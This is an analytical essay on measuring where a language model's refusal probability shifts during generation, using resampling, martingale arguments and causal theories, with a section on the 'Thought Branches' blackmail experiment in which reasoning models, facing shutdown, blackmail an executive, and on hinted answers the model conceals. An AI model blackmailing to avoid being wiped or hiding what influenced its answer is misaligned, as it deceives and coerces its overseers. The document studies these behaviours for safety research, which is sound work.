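Let V(s) be the refusal probability of a prefix s. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a more general quantity, the expected score of the finished text given how it begins. V(s) is the special case where a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Once the reply is complete, nothing random remains, so V is either 1 or 0.

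To estimate V(s), one generates n continuations from s, with the same model and sampler settings as the original run, and takes the share that refuse. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

```
√( V(s) × (1 − V(s)) / n )
```

With 100 continuations from "Okay", the estimate would typically be within about 0.05 of the true 0.4.

As in the worked example, V before a draw equals the average of V after it, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

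```
V(s) = Σ_a P(a | s) × V(s followed by a)
```

The expected change in V at each draw is therefore zero. At the first word, V rises by 0.15 with probability 0.7 and falls by 0.35 with probability 0.3, so the expected change is 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes it as a model of a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the current holdings. A standard theorem, which Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply to text generation in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, adds that the game stays fair when the number of rounds is random, provided it has an upper limit. Replies end at unpredictable points but have a maximum length. So the average of V at the end of all runs is still 0.75, with three quarters of runs at 1 and the rest at 0. (Zhu and colleagues'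 own martingale tracks how far the drawn tokens depart from their predicted probabilities. It measures variation in wording, not in refusal.)

### Adding up the steps

Call the change in V at each draw a step. The steps along a run add up exactly to the final outcome minus the starting probability:

| Text so far | V | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.75 | |
| "Okay" | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| "Okay so" | 0.10 | −0.30 |
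| Complete reply | 0 | −0.10 |

The total is −0.75. Every non-refusal to this prompt loses 0.75 in all, and every refusal gains 0.25.

The steps add up for any function of prefixes whose final value is the outcome, and Re and colleagues use the same sum for all such functions. V is special because its steps average zero at every prefix, so no step includes a change that someone could have expected.

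In the fifth reply, nearly half of the loss of refusal came at "Okay", 40% at "so" and the remaining 13% in the later text. The last row combines all the later tokens, so a finer measurement would replace the −0.10 with many smaller steps, some of which might be upward.

The sum does not explain why the sampler drew "Okay". The step of −0.35 only measures how much that draw mattered.

The size of a step depends partly on how probable the token was. If a token has probability p, then

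```
step = (1 − p) × (V after this token − average V after the other tokens)
```

For "Okay", this is 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.35. Because V stays between 0 and 1, a token with probability p can change it by at most 1 − p. For example, a token with probability 0.98 can change V by at most 0.02, whatever the token means.

The same rule applies to behaviours other than refusal. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a love story about a nurse from several openings. Making the nurse male in the opening led to more same-sex relationships. Making the nurse female changed little, because the model usually did so anyway and the average already reflected that.

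People mostly apply this method to replies that they already know lacked a refusal, so a downward trend in the curves is partly a result of choosing runs that ended at 0. Of the toy model's non-refusals, 28% open with "I" and 72% with "Okay", so their average V after the first word is 0.54, a fall of 0.21, even though the average over all runs does not change.

Individual curves can still rise and fall. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) plotted how the probability of a correct answer changed over the course of reasoning texts for maths problems. Even on runs that ended correctly, some stretches of reasoning made success less likely. The curves also had sharp drops and late jumps, and the late jumps came almost entirely from correct guesses.

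The largest steps in one run may not be where samples generally diverge. For a martingale, the average squared steps add up to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.1875 in the toy model. The first word contributes 28% of this variance, the word after "Okay" contributes 22%, and the later text contributes the remaining half. The first two words account for 0.65 of the 0.75 drop in the fifth reply's probability of refusal, but only half of the variation between samples.

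### Forking Paths Analysis

The method of resampling at every token comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which Eric Bigelow and three colleagues published in December 2024. They called it Forking Paths Analysis, and it works like this:

1. Generate one reply, the base path, by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, list up to ten possible tokens that have a probability of at least 5%.
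3. Add each of these tokens to the base path's text up to that position, and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Combine the answers at each position into one distribution, giving each token's continuations a weight equal to the token's probability.

The last step applies the averaging rule. Taken literally, the printed formula counts each continuation's probability twice, because it weights continuations by their probability even though likely ones already turn up more often in a random sample. The right estimate of V is a plain share of the continuations, without these weights.

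An investigator studying the fifth reply would use it as the base path and have the second model classify each continuation as a refusal or not.

The researchers analysed GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Analysing one base path took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars. They reduced each series of distributions to a curve showing the distance from the starting distribution, then fitted it with straight segments that could break at any point. They counted a base path as having a change point if the fit supported at least one break with about 90% confidence.

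The share of questions with a change point ranged from 0% for simple coin-flip puzzles to 63% for puzzles about the last letters of four names. It was 7% for short stories and between 27% and 43% for the other four tasks, which covered maths and general knowledge.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from clues that included her date of birth. The correct answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong actress. From then on, nearly all continuations gave her as the final answer. Other turning points were less obvious. In a maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at one point and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

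In the last-letter puzzles, many of the changes came when the model wrote down its answer. These turning points are real but not very informative. The equivalent for refusal would be finding that a reply stopped being a refusal when it gave the requested instructions.

The distance from the start also doesn't show whether V rose or fell. If V starts at 0.75, then 0.60 and 0.90 are equally far away, so a jump from one to the other would not show. When the only outcomes are refusal and no refusal, it is better to look for breaks in V itself.

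### Tokens the run did not draw

Change points appear only along the base path. To find alternatives that would have changed the outcome if the model had drawn them, the same paper uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The hazard h at a position is the total probability of the alternative tokens that would change the outcome distribution by more than some threshold. The survival function S is meant to be the chance of reaching position t without drawing any such token. The paper prints it as

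```
S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)
```

This does not fit the description. The standard form is

```
S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))
```

In the worked run, replacing "Okay" with "I" changes V by 0.5, and replacing "so" with "but" changes it by 0.75. Both changes exceed the threshold used for the paper's summary figures, so the hazards are 0.7 and 0.4. The standard form gives a survival of 0.30 after the first word and 0.18 after the second, where 0.18 is the probability that a sample opens "Okay so". The printed form gives 0.30 and then 0.72, but survival cannot increase. The paper's curves fall gradually, and its average final survival is between 0.13 and 0.33 depending on the task, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the calculations.

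The average survival for the coin-flip puzzles was only 0.20, which is hard to explain. These puzzles had no change points, and the paper concludes that GPT-3.5 had settled on its answer from the beginning. If an answer has a probability of 0.99 at some prefix, the tokens that would lower it by more than 0.4 can have a combined probability of at most 2.5%. That is below the 5% cutoff, so the measured hazard should have been almost zero. The change-point result seems more reliable than the survival figure.

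### Cheaper searches

Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the square of the run's length. A run that is twice as long has twice as many prefixes, and each continuation is also about twice as long.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, appeared in the same month as Forking Paths Analysis and describes a search that needs less computation. The search estimates the probability of success at both ends of a solution. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the solution and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. For a run of 1,000 tokens with one turning point, estimates at about a dozen prefixes would be enough.

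This search can miss turning points that cancel out. If V fell from 0.75 to 0.40 and later returned to 0.75, the values at the two ends would match and the search would stop. According to the report, the search is certain to find every such token only if the probability moves in nearly one direction throughout, and the tokens it finds are often choices that lead to a less promising approach rather than mistakes. "Okay" is similar, since nothing is wrong with it as an opening.

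In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from fewer continuations. (An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.) They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each option they followed and 1,000 on two of the questions. As the number of continuations grew, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, so much of the jaggedness in curves from small samples is noise. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as the standard error predicts.

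Bigelow and colleagues pooled results from neighbouring prefixes, which usually have nearly the same V, but not across detected forks. When they resampled every 4 tokens, estimates from 30 continuations with pooling were about as accurate as estimates from 100 without it. But pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw data at forks that changed the distribution by 0.20 or more, where an investigator most needs accuracy. Both large steps in the worked run are bigger than 0.20. With 30 continuations, the error near forks more than doubled when they resampled every 16 tokens instead of every 4.

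### Uncertain words that change nothing

An even cheaper approach avoids resampling and looks for positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. The standard measure of this is entropy:

```
H = − Σ_a P(a | s) × log₂ P(a | s)
```

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in reasoning texts had low entropy, and that the highest-entropy tokens tended to connect one part of the reasoning to the next. It called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often lead to different branches.

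Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, found that the choice of token at many of these positions makes no difference to the answer. For example, a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", which makes the entropy high, but either choice leads to the same answer. Their method starts with the positions of highest entropy, substitutes the most likely alternatives, and generates continuations from each. It keeps a position only if enough of the continuations reach a different answer.

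*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that most tokens that helped plan a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped with planning. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether high entropy marks a genuine fork or just uncertainty.

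The formula for a step explains why the two measures come apart. The first and last rows of this table are invented, and the middle two come from the worked run:

| Draw | Probability of the drawn token | Entropy in bits | Step in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can't" rather than "cannot" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "so" rather than "but" | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.30 |
| "Okay" rather than "I" | 0.30 | 0.88 | −0.35 |
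| A rare compliant word rather than the usual refusing one | 0.03 | 0.19 | −0.87 |

In the last row, V is 0.95 after the usual word and 0.05 after the rare one. Entropy ranks these four draws in exactly the wrong order because it is high where the candidate tokens are harmless synonyms and low where one token is nearly certain, even if the sampler drew a different one.

The last row matters most for a model that nearly always refuses. If V is 0.999, a single token can lower it to 0.5 only if that token had a probability of 0.002 or less. Any method that first selects positions by entropy, including the one Pang and colleagues propose, could miss such a token. The 5% cutoff in Forking Paths Analysis would also exclude it, so an investigator should always include the token that the run drew.

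The probability of the drawn token is also an unreliable guide. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a change point, and many of the clearest change points were at high-probability tokens. A token with a probability of 0.95 cannot change V by more than 0.05, so some of these change points must reflect noise, a gradual shift, or a break that the fit placed slightly too early or too late.

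### Refusals in reasoning models

The fullest study of where refusals form is a 2025 paper by Yamaguchi and colleagues, which they have since revised. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and added 500 more borderline ones for their first experiment. For each prompt, four models wrote five reasoning texts and then five answers to each text. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

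If a model had settled the matter before it started reasoning, the choice of reasoning text would make no difference to the spread of the scores. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores:

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
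| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25 from the same source. If a model refused a prompt with probability 0.9 whatever its reasoning, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.28 for 25 answers to about 0.17 for five. The effect is smaller when refusal and compliance are equally likely. The smaller sample could account for a good part of the fall in Qwen3-8B, but not for the near disappearance of the spread in gpt-oss-20b.

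In their second experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which the outcome settled. They cut reasoning texts off after each sentence and generated ten continuations from each prefix. They did this on two of the models, with 32 prompts for each.

In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, the spread fell sharply near the start and often vanished after the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell gradually over the whole text. A run with a gradual fall may have no turning point, because it can move away from refusal in many small steps. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison does not show that distillation caused the difference.

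The 32 prompts were not typical, because the researchers drew them from prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 once the reasoning was fixed. If scores are only 0 or 1, a standard deviation of at least 0.43 requires a refusal probability between about 0.25 and 0.75, so the toy model's prompt would barely qualify. This selection guaranteed that the outcome was open at the start and settled by the end of the reasoning. It did not determine how quickly the outcome settled, so the contrast between the models is still informative, but only for prompts of this kind.

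In a further test on one harmful request, the researchers took several opening sentences that the Llama model had written and generated 15 continuations from each opening alone. The average compliance score was 0.98 after an opening in which the model treated the task as something it was trying to work out for itself. The score was 0.00 after an opening with nearly the same content that described the task as a question from someone else. Sampling noise does not explain a difference that large, although 15 refusals in a row are compatible with a compliance rate of up to 18%.

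The same two openings had a similar effect on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model. They scored 1.00 and 0.13. But for a different request, two openings scored 0.98 and 0.48 on the Llama model even though both presented the task as the model's own in almost the same words. It would be hard to predict from a sentence's meaning alone how much it changes V.

Measuring V after each sentence takes much less compute than measuring it after each token, and the steps still add up to the total change in V. But a sentence's step is the sum of its tokens' steps, so a rise and a fall within one sentence can cancel out. A large step also doesn't show whether the sentence caused the outcome or the model would have reached it without that sentence.

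### How many continuations are enough

An estimated drop has a larger error than either of the two probabilities it compares. With n continuations from each prefix, the standard error of the drop from V₁ to V₂ is

```
√( V₁(1 − V₁)/n + V₂(1 − V₂)/n )
```

For the first drop in the worked run, from 0.75 to 0.40, this gives:

| Continuations per prefix | Standard error | Drop divided by standard error |
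|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 5.4 |

If V had not changed, a difference at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time with ten continuations, so even the large drop in this example is weak evidence for a turning point. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ten continuations per prefix. The curve for any one of their runs is therefore no steadier than this, although their averages over 32 prompts are.

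Using the next-token probabilities can reduce the error without extra sampling. The investigator could generate ten continuations from "I" and ten from "Okay", instead of ten from the prompt and ten from "Okay". The forward pass gives the exact probabilities of the two words, so the step is 0.7 times the difference between their refusal rates. Its standard error is 0.13, so the same drop is 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.7. Forking Paths Analysis already has this advantage.

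Searching a long run for its largest drop also risks finding one that is only noise. Suppose V stays at 0.5 over 100 sentences, and someone estimates it from ten continuations after each sentence. Almost nine times in ten, at least one sentence will seem to lower V by 0.5 or more, which is larger than either of the real drops in the worked run.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026), which studies tokens that make a correct maths answer less likely, warns that for this reason the absolute size of an estimated drop is unreliable. It counts only statistically significant drops, but testing many tokens will still produce some false positives. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested 200 kinds of token for an effect on a model's performance and found 10 significant results at the 5% level, the number expected by chance. None survived a correction for the number of tests. However, all ten effects were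 in the same direction, which would be unlikely if they were all noise, so there was evidence that some of these tokens mattered, but not enough to identify which.

A real drop will also tend to look too large if it is picked out for its size. With ten continuations per prefix, the drop of 0.35 at "Okay" would be measured as 0.5 or more about three times in ten. An investigator who reported only drops of at least 0.5 would miss it most of the time and overstate it whenever they reported it. To avoid this, the investigator can choose the prefix using one set of continuations and measure the drop using a fresh set. With 100 new continuations on each side of "Okay", the second estimate would usually be between 0.22 and 0.48, however large the first one was.

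## When a turning point counts as a cause

A confirmed sharp drop in the refusal probability V does not by itself show that the text at that point caused the missing refusal. V averages over all the ways a reply could continue, but the run continued in only one of them. A word can therefore lower V sharply and have little to do with why this run lacked a refusal, or be a cause even though V hardly changed.

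### Lewis on chancy causes

In Lewis's original theory, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. This rarely gives a clear answer for chance events, because even without the cause the effect would usually have had some chance of happening. Lewis therefore compares chances. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives, an event e depends causally on an event c if

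```
without c, the chance of e would have been much less than it actually was
```

In Lewis's example, someone connects a bomb to a radioactive source and a Geiger counter so that the bomb explodes after a certain number of clicks. If it explodes, connecting it caused the explosion, even though it might never have gone off after being connected.

In the fifth reply, the toy model would have written "but" if it had not written "so", and the chance of a non-refusal would have been 0.15 instead of 0.9. Without "Okay" it would have written "I", and the chance would have been 0.1 instead of 0.6. By Lewis's test, both words helped to cause the missing refusal. (The effect here is that no refusal followed in the rest of the text, since a cause and its effect must be distinct.)

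A word can pass this test without producing a large step in V, because steps shrink as the drawn word becomes more probable. Suppose a word has probability 0.98, and V is 0.1 after it but 0.9 after any other word. Drawing the word lowers V by only 0.016, which few resampling experiments could detect. Yet with any other word, the chance of a non-refusal would have been 0.1 instead of 0.9. An investigator who looks only for sharp drops will miss causes of this kind.

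The definition sets no threshold for "much less". A sentence that raises the chance of a non-refusal from 0.001 to 0.01 makes it ten times as likely but hardly affects V. Whether the sentence counts as a cause depends on whether we compare the two probabilities by ratio or by difference.

### When a later word reverses the effect

About 7% of the toy model's non-refusals open with "Okay but". Suppose one of them begins "Okay, but only in outline" and then gives a brief answer. Suppose also that "only" had a probability of 0.1 and lowered V to 0.05.

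| Word drawn | V after it | Step | Chance of no refusal | That chance if another word had come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "but" | 0.85 | +0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| "only" | 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Rest of the reply | 0 | −0.05 | 1 | |

"Only" is clearly a cause. "Okay" also passes the test if we look at the chances just after the model wrote it, when the chance of a refusal had dropped sharply. The next word, "but", almost cancelled that drop before the refusal was lost. It brought the chance of a non-refusal down to 0.15, hardly more than the 0.10 it would have been after "I".

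Philosophers know this difficulty well. Fenton-Glynn, who extends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's deterministic definition of "actual cause" to chance events, discusses "probabilistic fizzling", in which an influence dies out before it produces the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* sets out Ellery Eells's theory of causation in single cases. If we follow the probability over time, we could require that an increase last until the effect occurs. The increase due to "Okay" did not last, so under this rule the word would get little or no credit for this non-refusal, although it would still get credit for the non-refusal that opened "Okay so".

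"But" is harder to classify. It raised the refusal probability, so the refusal seems to have failed to appear despite it, though the probabilities alone don't settle this. Sober points out in *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* that cases with the same probabilities can differ in what caused what. He cites two examples he had discussed with Eells. In one, something kicks a golf ball off course, and by luck the ball still goes into the hole. In the other, someone sprays a plant with weedkiller, and it survives. Both the kick and the spray made the outcome less likely. The kick still helped to cause it, because the ball reached the hole by the path the kick gave it, but the spray did not cause the plant to survive.

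In "Okay, but only in outline", the word "but" resembles the kick because it led to the phrase that took the place of a refusal. If the model had instead followed "Okay, but" with a new sentence that began a full answer, "but" would have been more like the spray. V could follow the same curve in both replies, so the investigator has to read the text to tell them apart.

Lewis's full theory handles the kick because it counts c as a cause of e if a chain of dependences connects them, even if e does not depend on c directly. On this theory, "but" is a cause of the missing refusal, because "only" was much more likely after "but" than it would have been after "so", and the missing refusal depended on "only". For text, this seems to count too many words as causes. Almost every word makes some later word much more likely, so chains like this will connect most of a reply to its outcome.

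### A sentence the model would have written anyway

The opposite problem arises when removing a real cause changes almost nothing. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, doesn't fire. The dictator would have died even without the first shot, because the second assassin would have fired. Lewis, in *Causation*, calls the second assassin a preempted potential cause, something that would have caused the effect if the actual cause had been absent.

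Reasoning models often have backups like this because they return to the same ideas. Imagine a version of the toy model that reasons before it replies, and suppose that in one run it writes "The purpose is harmless" and then answers. The chance of a non-refusal is 0.9 if this sentence appears anywhere in the reasoning and 0.15 if it does not (the same figures as for "so" and "but"). If the model doesn't write the sentence at this point, it has a 0.9 chance of writing it later. Without the sentence here, the chance of a non-refusal is therefore

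```
0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.825
```

This probability is not much less than 0.9, so the sentence fails Lewis's direct test. With 100 continuations on each side, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors. But a run in which the sentence never appears has only a 0.15 chance of lacking a refusal.

Lewis solves the assassins' case with a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to fire. Such an intermediate step is harder to find in a text. A sentence stays in the prefix and can affect every later token directly, so there may be no later sentence that corresponds to the bullet.

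### Beckers's definition of an actual cause

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) deals with backups by ignoring them in a controlled way. His causal models consist of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each effect that lists the values it might take given its causes. An outcome counterfactually depends on an event if the outcome might have been different had the event been different. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in either the model or some structural simplification of the model.

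A structural simplification removes arrows. Once an arrow is removed, the effect's equation must allow every value the effect could have had under any value of the removed cause. No other route may remain between the two variables, and the remaining causes must still be enough to determine what actually happened.

To apply this to the backup case, suppose for simplicity that the sentence guarantees a non-refusal and that the model would certainly have written it later. S₁ is 1 if the sentence appears at this point, and S₂ is 1 if it appears later:

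```
Original:    S₂ = 1 if S₁ = 0, otherwise 0
             no refusal if S₁ = 1 or S₂ = 1, otherwise a refusal

Simplified:  no refusal if S₁ = 1, otherwise either outcome
```

In the original model, the reply lacks a refusal whatever the value of S₁. The simplified model leaves out the arrow from S₂ to the outcome, so the reply might have been a refusal if the earlier sentence had not appeared. That makes the earlier sentence an actual cause in the simplified model. The later sentence, which the language model never wrote, cannot become a cause in the same way, because that would require removing the arrow from S₁ to the outcome, and S₂ = 0 is not enough by itself to prevent a refusal.

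Beckers justifies ignoring the backup by considering how people learn causal models. The model they learn is usually the simplest one that fits the available data, so the real system may allow outcomes that nobody has seen. Each simplification removes arrows to produce a rival model that allows more outcomes, and the rival is less plausible the more arrows are removed. This reasoning suits an investigator who has seen a sentence reappear in nine continuations out of ten and cannot be sure that it always would.

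The definition is less helpful with "Okay, but only in outline". If the model had written "I" instead of "Okay", the reply might have been a refusal, so "Okay" is an actual cause. But the reply might also have been a refusal if the model had written "so" instead of "but", since one in ten replies that open "Okay so" refuses. That makes "but" an actual cause too, because a refusal was still possible, though much less likely. Under the simple semantics, which runs the model afresh after any change, almost every word the model drew before the outcome became certain is an actual cause for the same reason. Beckers's definition considers only whether an outcome is possible, and he leaves a probabilistic version to future work. Without that version, the definition can identify a cause that a backup hides, but it cannot separate important causes from trivial ones.

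### Replacing one sentence

Researchers who study reasoning models have faced the same problems in a practical form. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure what they call the counterfactual importance of a sentence in three steps:

1. Generate 100 continuations that start just after the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else or perhaps the same thing again.
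2. Compare the two distributions of final answers.
3. In the second set, keep only the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

If Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ its replacement, A the answer with the original and A′ the answer without it, the importance is

```
importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ unlike Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]
D_KL[p ‖ q]    = Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )
```

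The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The researchers judge similarity of meaning by converting each sentence to a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two lists. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median for all pairs of sentences in their data.

Step 3 applies Lewis's test for events to sentences. For example, if we treat "so" in the fifth reply as a sentence, comparing V before and after it gives a divergence of 0.31. Excluding the continuations that also start with "so" raises the divergence to 1.55, because we are then comparing "so" with "but".

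However, the measure has no sign, like the distances in Forking Paths Analysis. In the reply that opened "Okay but", the word "but" would score 1.40, almost as much as "so" in the fifth reply, even though "but" made a refusal more likely.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. Sentences containing plans or doubts about earlier steps affected the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most.

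One problem shows why the two methods disagree. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point misses the turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion. An investigator who forced a reply after each sentence of reasoning could likewise miss a decision to look at the request differently.

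### Keeping the content out

Step 3 checks only the first new sentence, so it misses an idea that returns later. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle outcomes with several sufficient causes or a model's tendency to correct its own errors. In the backup example, the importance of "The purpose is harmless" would be only 0.03.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove a sentence repeatedly. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until no close match appears. The sentence's resilience is the number of times its content comes back. A sentence with a 0.9 chance of returning after each removal would come back nine times on average.

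They then define a stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++:

```
importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ unlike Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]
```

The only change is that every later sentence, not just the first, has to differ from the original. In the backup example, the measure then compares a 0.15 chance of a non-refusal with a 0.9 chance, and the importance rises from 0.03 to 1.55. Like Beckers's definition, the measure depends on what would have happened without the backup, but it also gives the size of the effect.

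The method researchers use to keep a removed sentence's content from returning can bias the result. Suppose the sentence has no effect and 60% of continuations lack a refusal. The sentence might still come back in 80% of the non-refusals and only 10% of the refusals, because refusals are short. If researchers generated complete continuations and discarded every one that contained the sentence, only 25% of the rest would lack a refusal, and the sentence would look like a powerful cause of non-refusal. Resampling from the place where the content returns largely avoids this bias, because it keeps the text up to that place and replaces only what follows.

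### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario from earlier research on misbehaving AI agents. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The researchers took 20 base runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning, and another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

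Self-preservation statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had a measured effect on blackmail that is indistinguishable from zero, though they appear in many of the reasoning texts and look like an obvious explanation. In all four models, they had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence, coming back only about one to four times. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points. Two sets of 100 samples from the same evenly split distribution would diverge by more than that, about 0.01 on average, by chance.

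Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle with a threat to expose the affair, had a clearly larger effect. By the simpler measure, every kind of sentence had fairly similar importance, so this difference appeared only when the content had to stay absent.

The experiment is good evidence that writing the self-preservation sentences did not cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about whether self-preservation did. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that they did not measure what happens inside the model. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt however many sentences the researchers remove, and the model could respond to them without stating a wish to survive. For the same reason, an investigator who found that the sentence "The purpose is harmless" had no effect on whether the model refused could not conclude that the purpose stated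 in the request had no effect.

### Replacements the model would not have written

Many earlier studies changed a reasoning text by inserting handwritten sentences, which takes much less computation than resampling. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. At a chosen point, they inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different run. For resampling, they had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

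Most sentences from outside the run barely changed the rate of bad behaviour. Sentences sampled from the model at that point had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Outside sentences had smaller effects even when an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities chose them.

The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion, here and in a set of maths problems:

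| Setting | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Drawn from the model | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Drawn from the model | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Maths | Drawn from the model | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

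In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as sentences sampled from the model. The difference in final behaviour must therefore have arisen mostly later, or from the content of the new plans. This fits Macar and colleagues' explanation, in slides from March 2026, that a model tends to ignore or overwrite text it would not have produced. In maths, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than sampled ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

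The next-token distribution depends only on the prefix, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a sampled one with identical wording. Sampling from the model is a way to find wordings that fit the run.

It is also the right way to answer Lewis's question, which is what would have happened without the original sentence. If the toy model had not drawn "Okay", it would have drawn "I", after which V is 0.9. An investigator who replaced "Okay" with "Sorry" might find a V of 0.99, but the model never opens with "Sorry", so that figure doesn't measure what "Okay" did in this run. It measures how the model reacts when someone inserts "Sorry". A developer who plans to insert reminders into a model's reasoning needs to know that, but explaining the fifth reply doesn't require it.

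### Influence without a turning point

All these methods look for a sentence with a large effect, but some runs may not have one. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

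They then copied the first sentence of that text into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text, without a jump at any one sentence. The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* describes the hint's influence as smooth and cumulative. One sign of this influence was that the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it.

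Some rise was inevitable because the researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer. The rise didn't have to be gradual, though, since the same texts could have switched to that answer in one sentence. With 100 continuations, the estimates have a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small jumps may go undetected, but large ones would be visible in the curves.

If V fell from 0.75 to 0 over 75 sentences, by 0.01 at each, no sentence would have made the chance of a non-refusal much higher than it would have been without it. None would be a cause by Lewis's direct test, and linking the sentences in a chain would not help, because each link has to pass the same test. The hint passes more easily, at least on questions where it had a large effect. The cause of a missing refusal could likewise be something in the request, such as the sender's stated purpose, that makes answering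 slightly more likely at every sentence. An investigator could then identify the cause by changing the request, but would find no point at which the run turned away from refusal.

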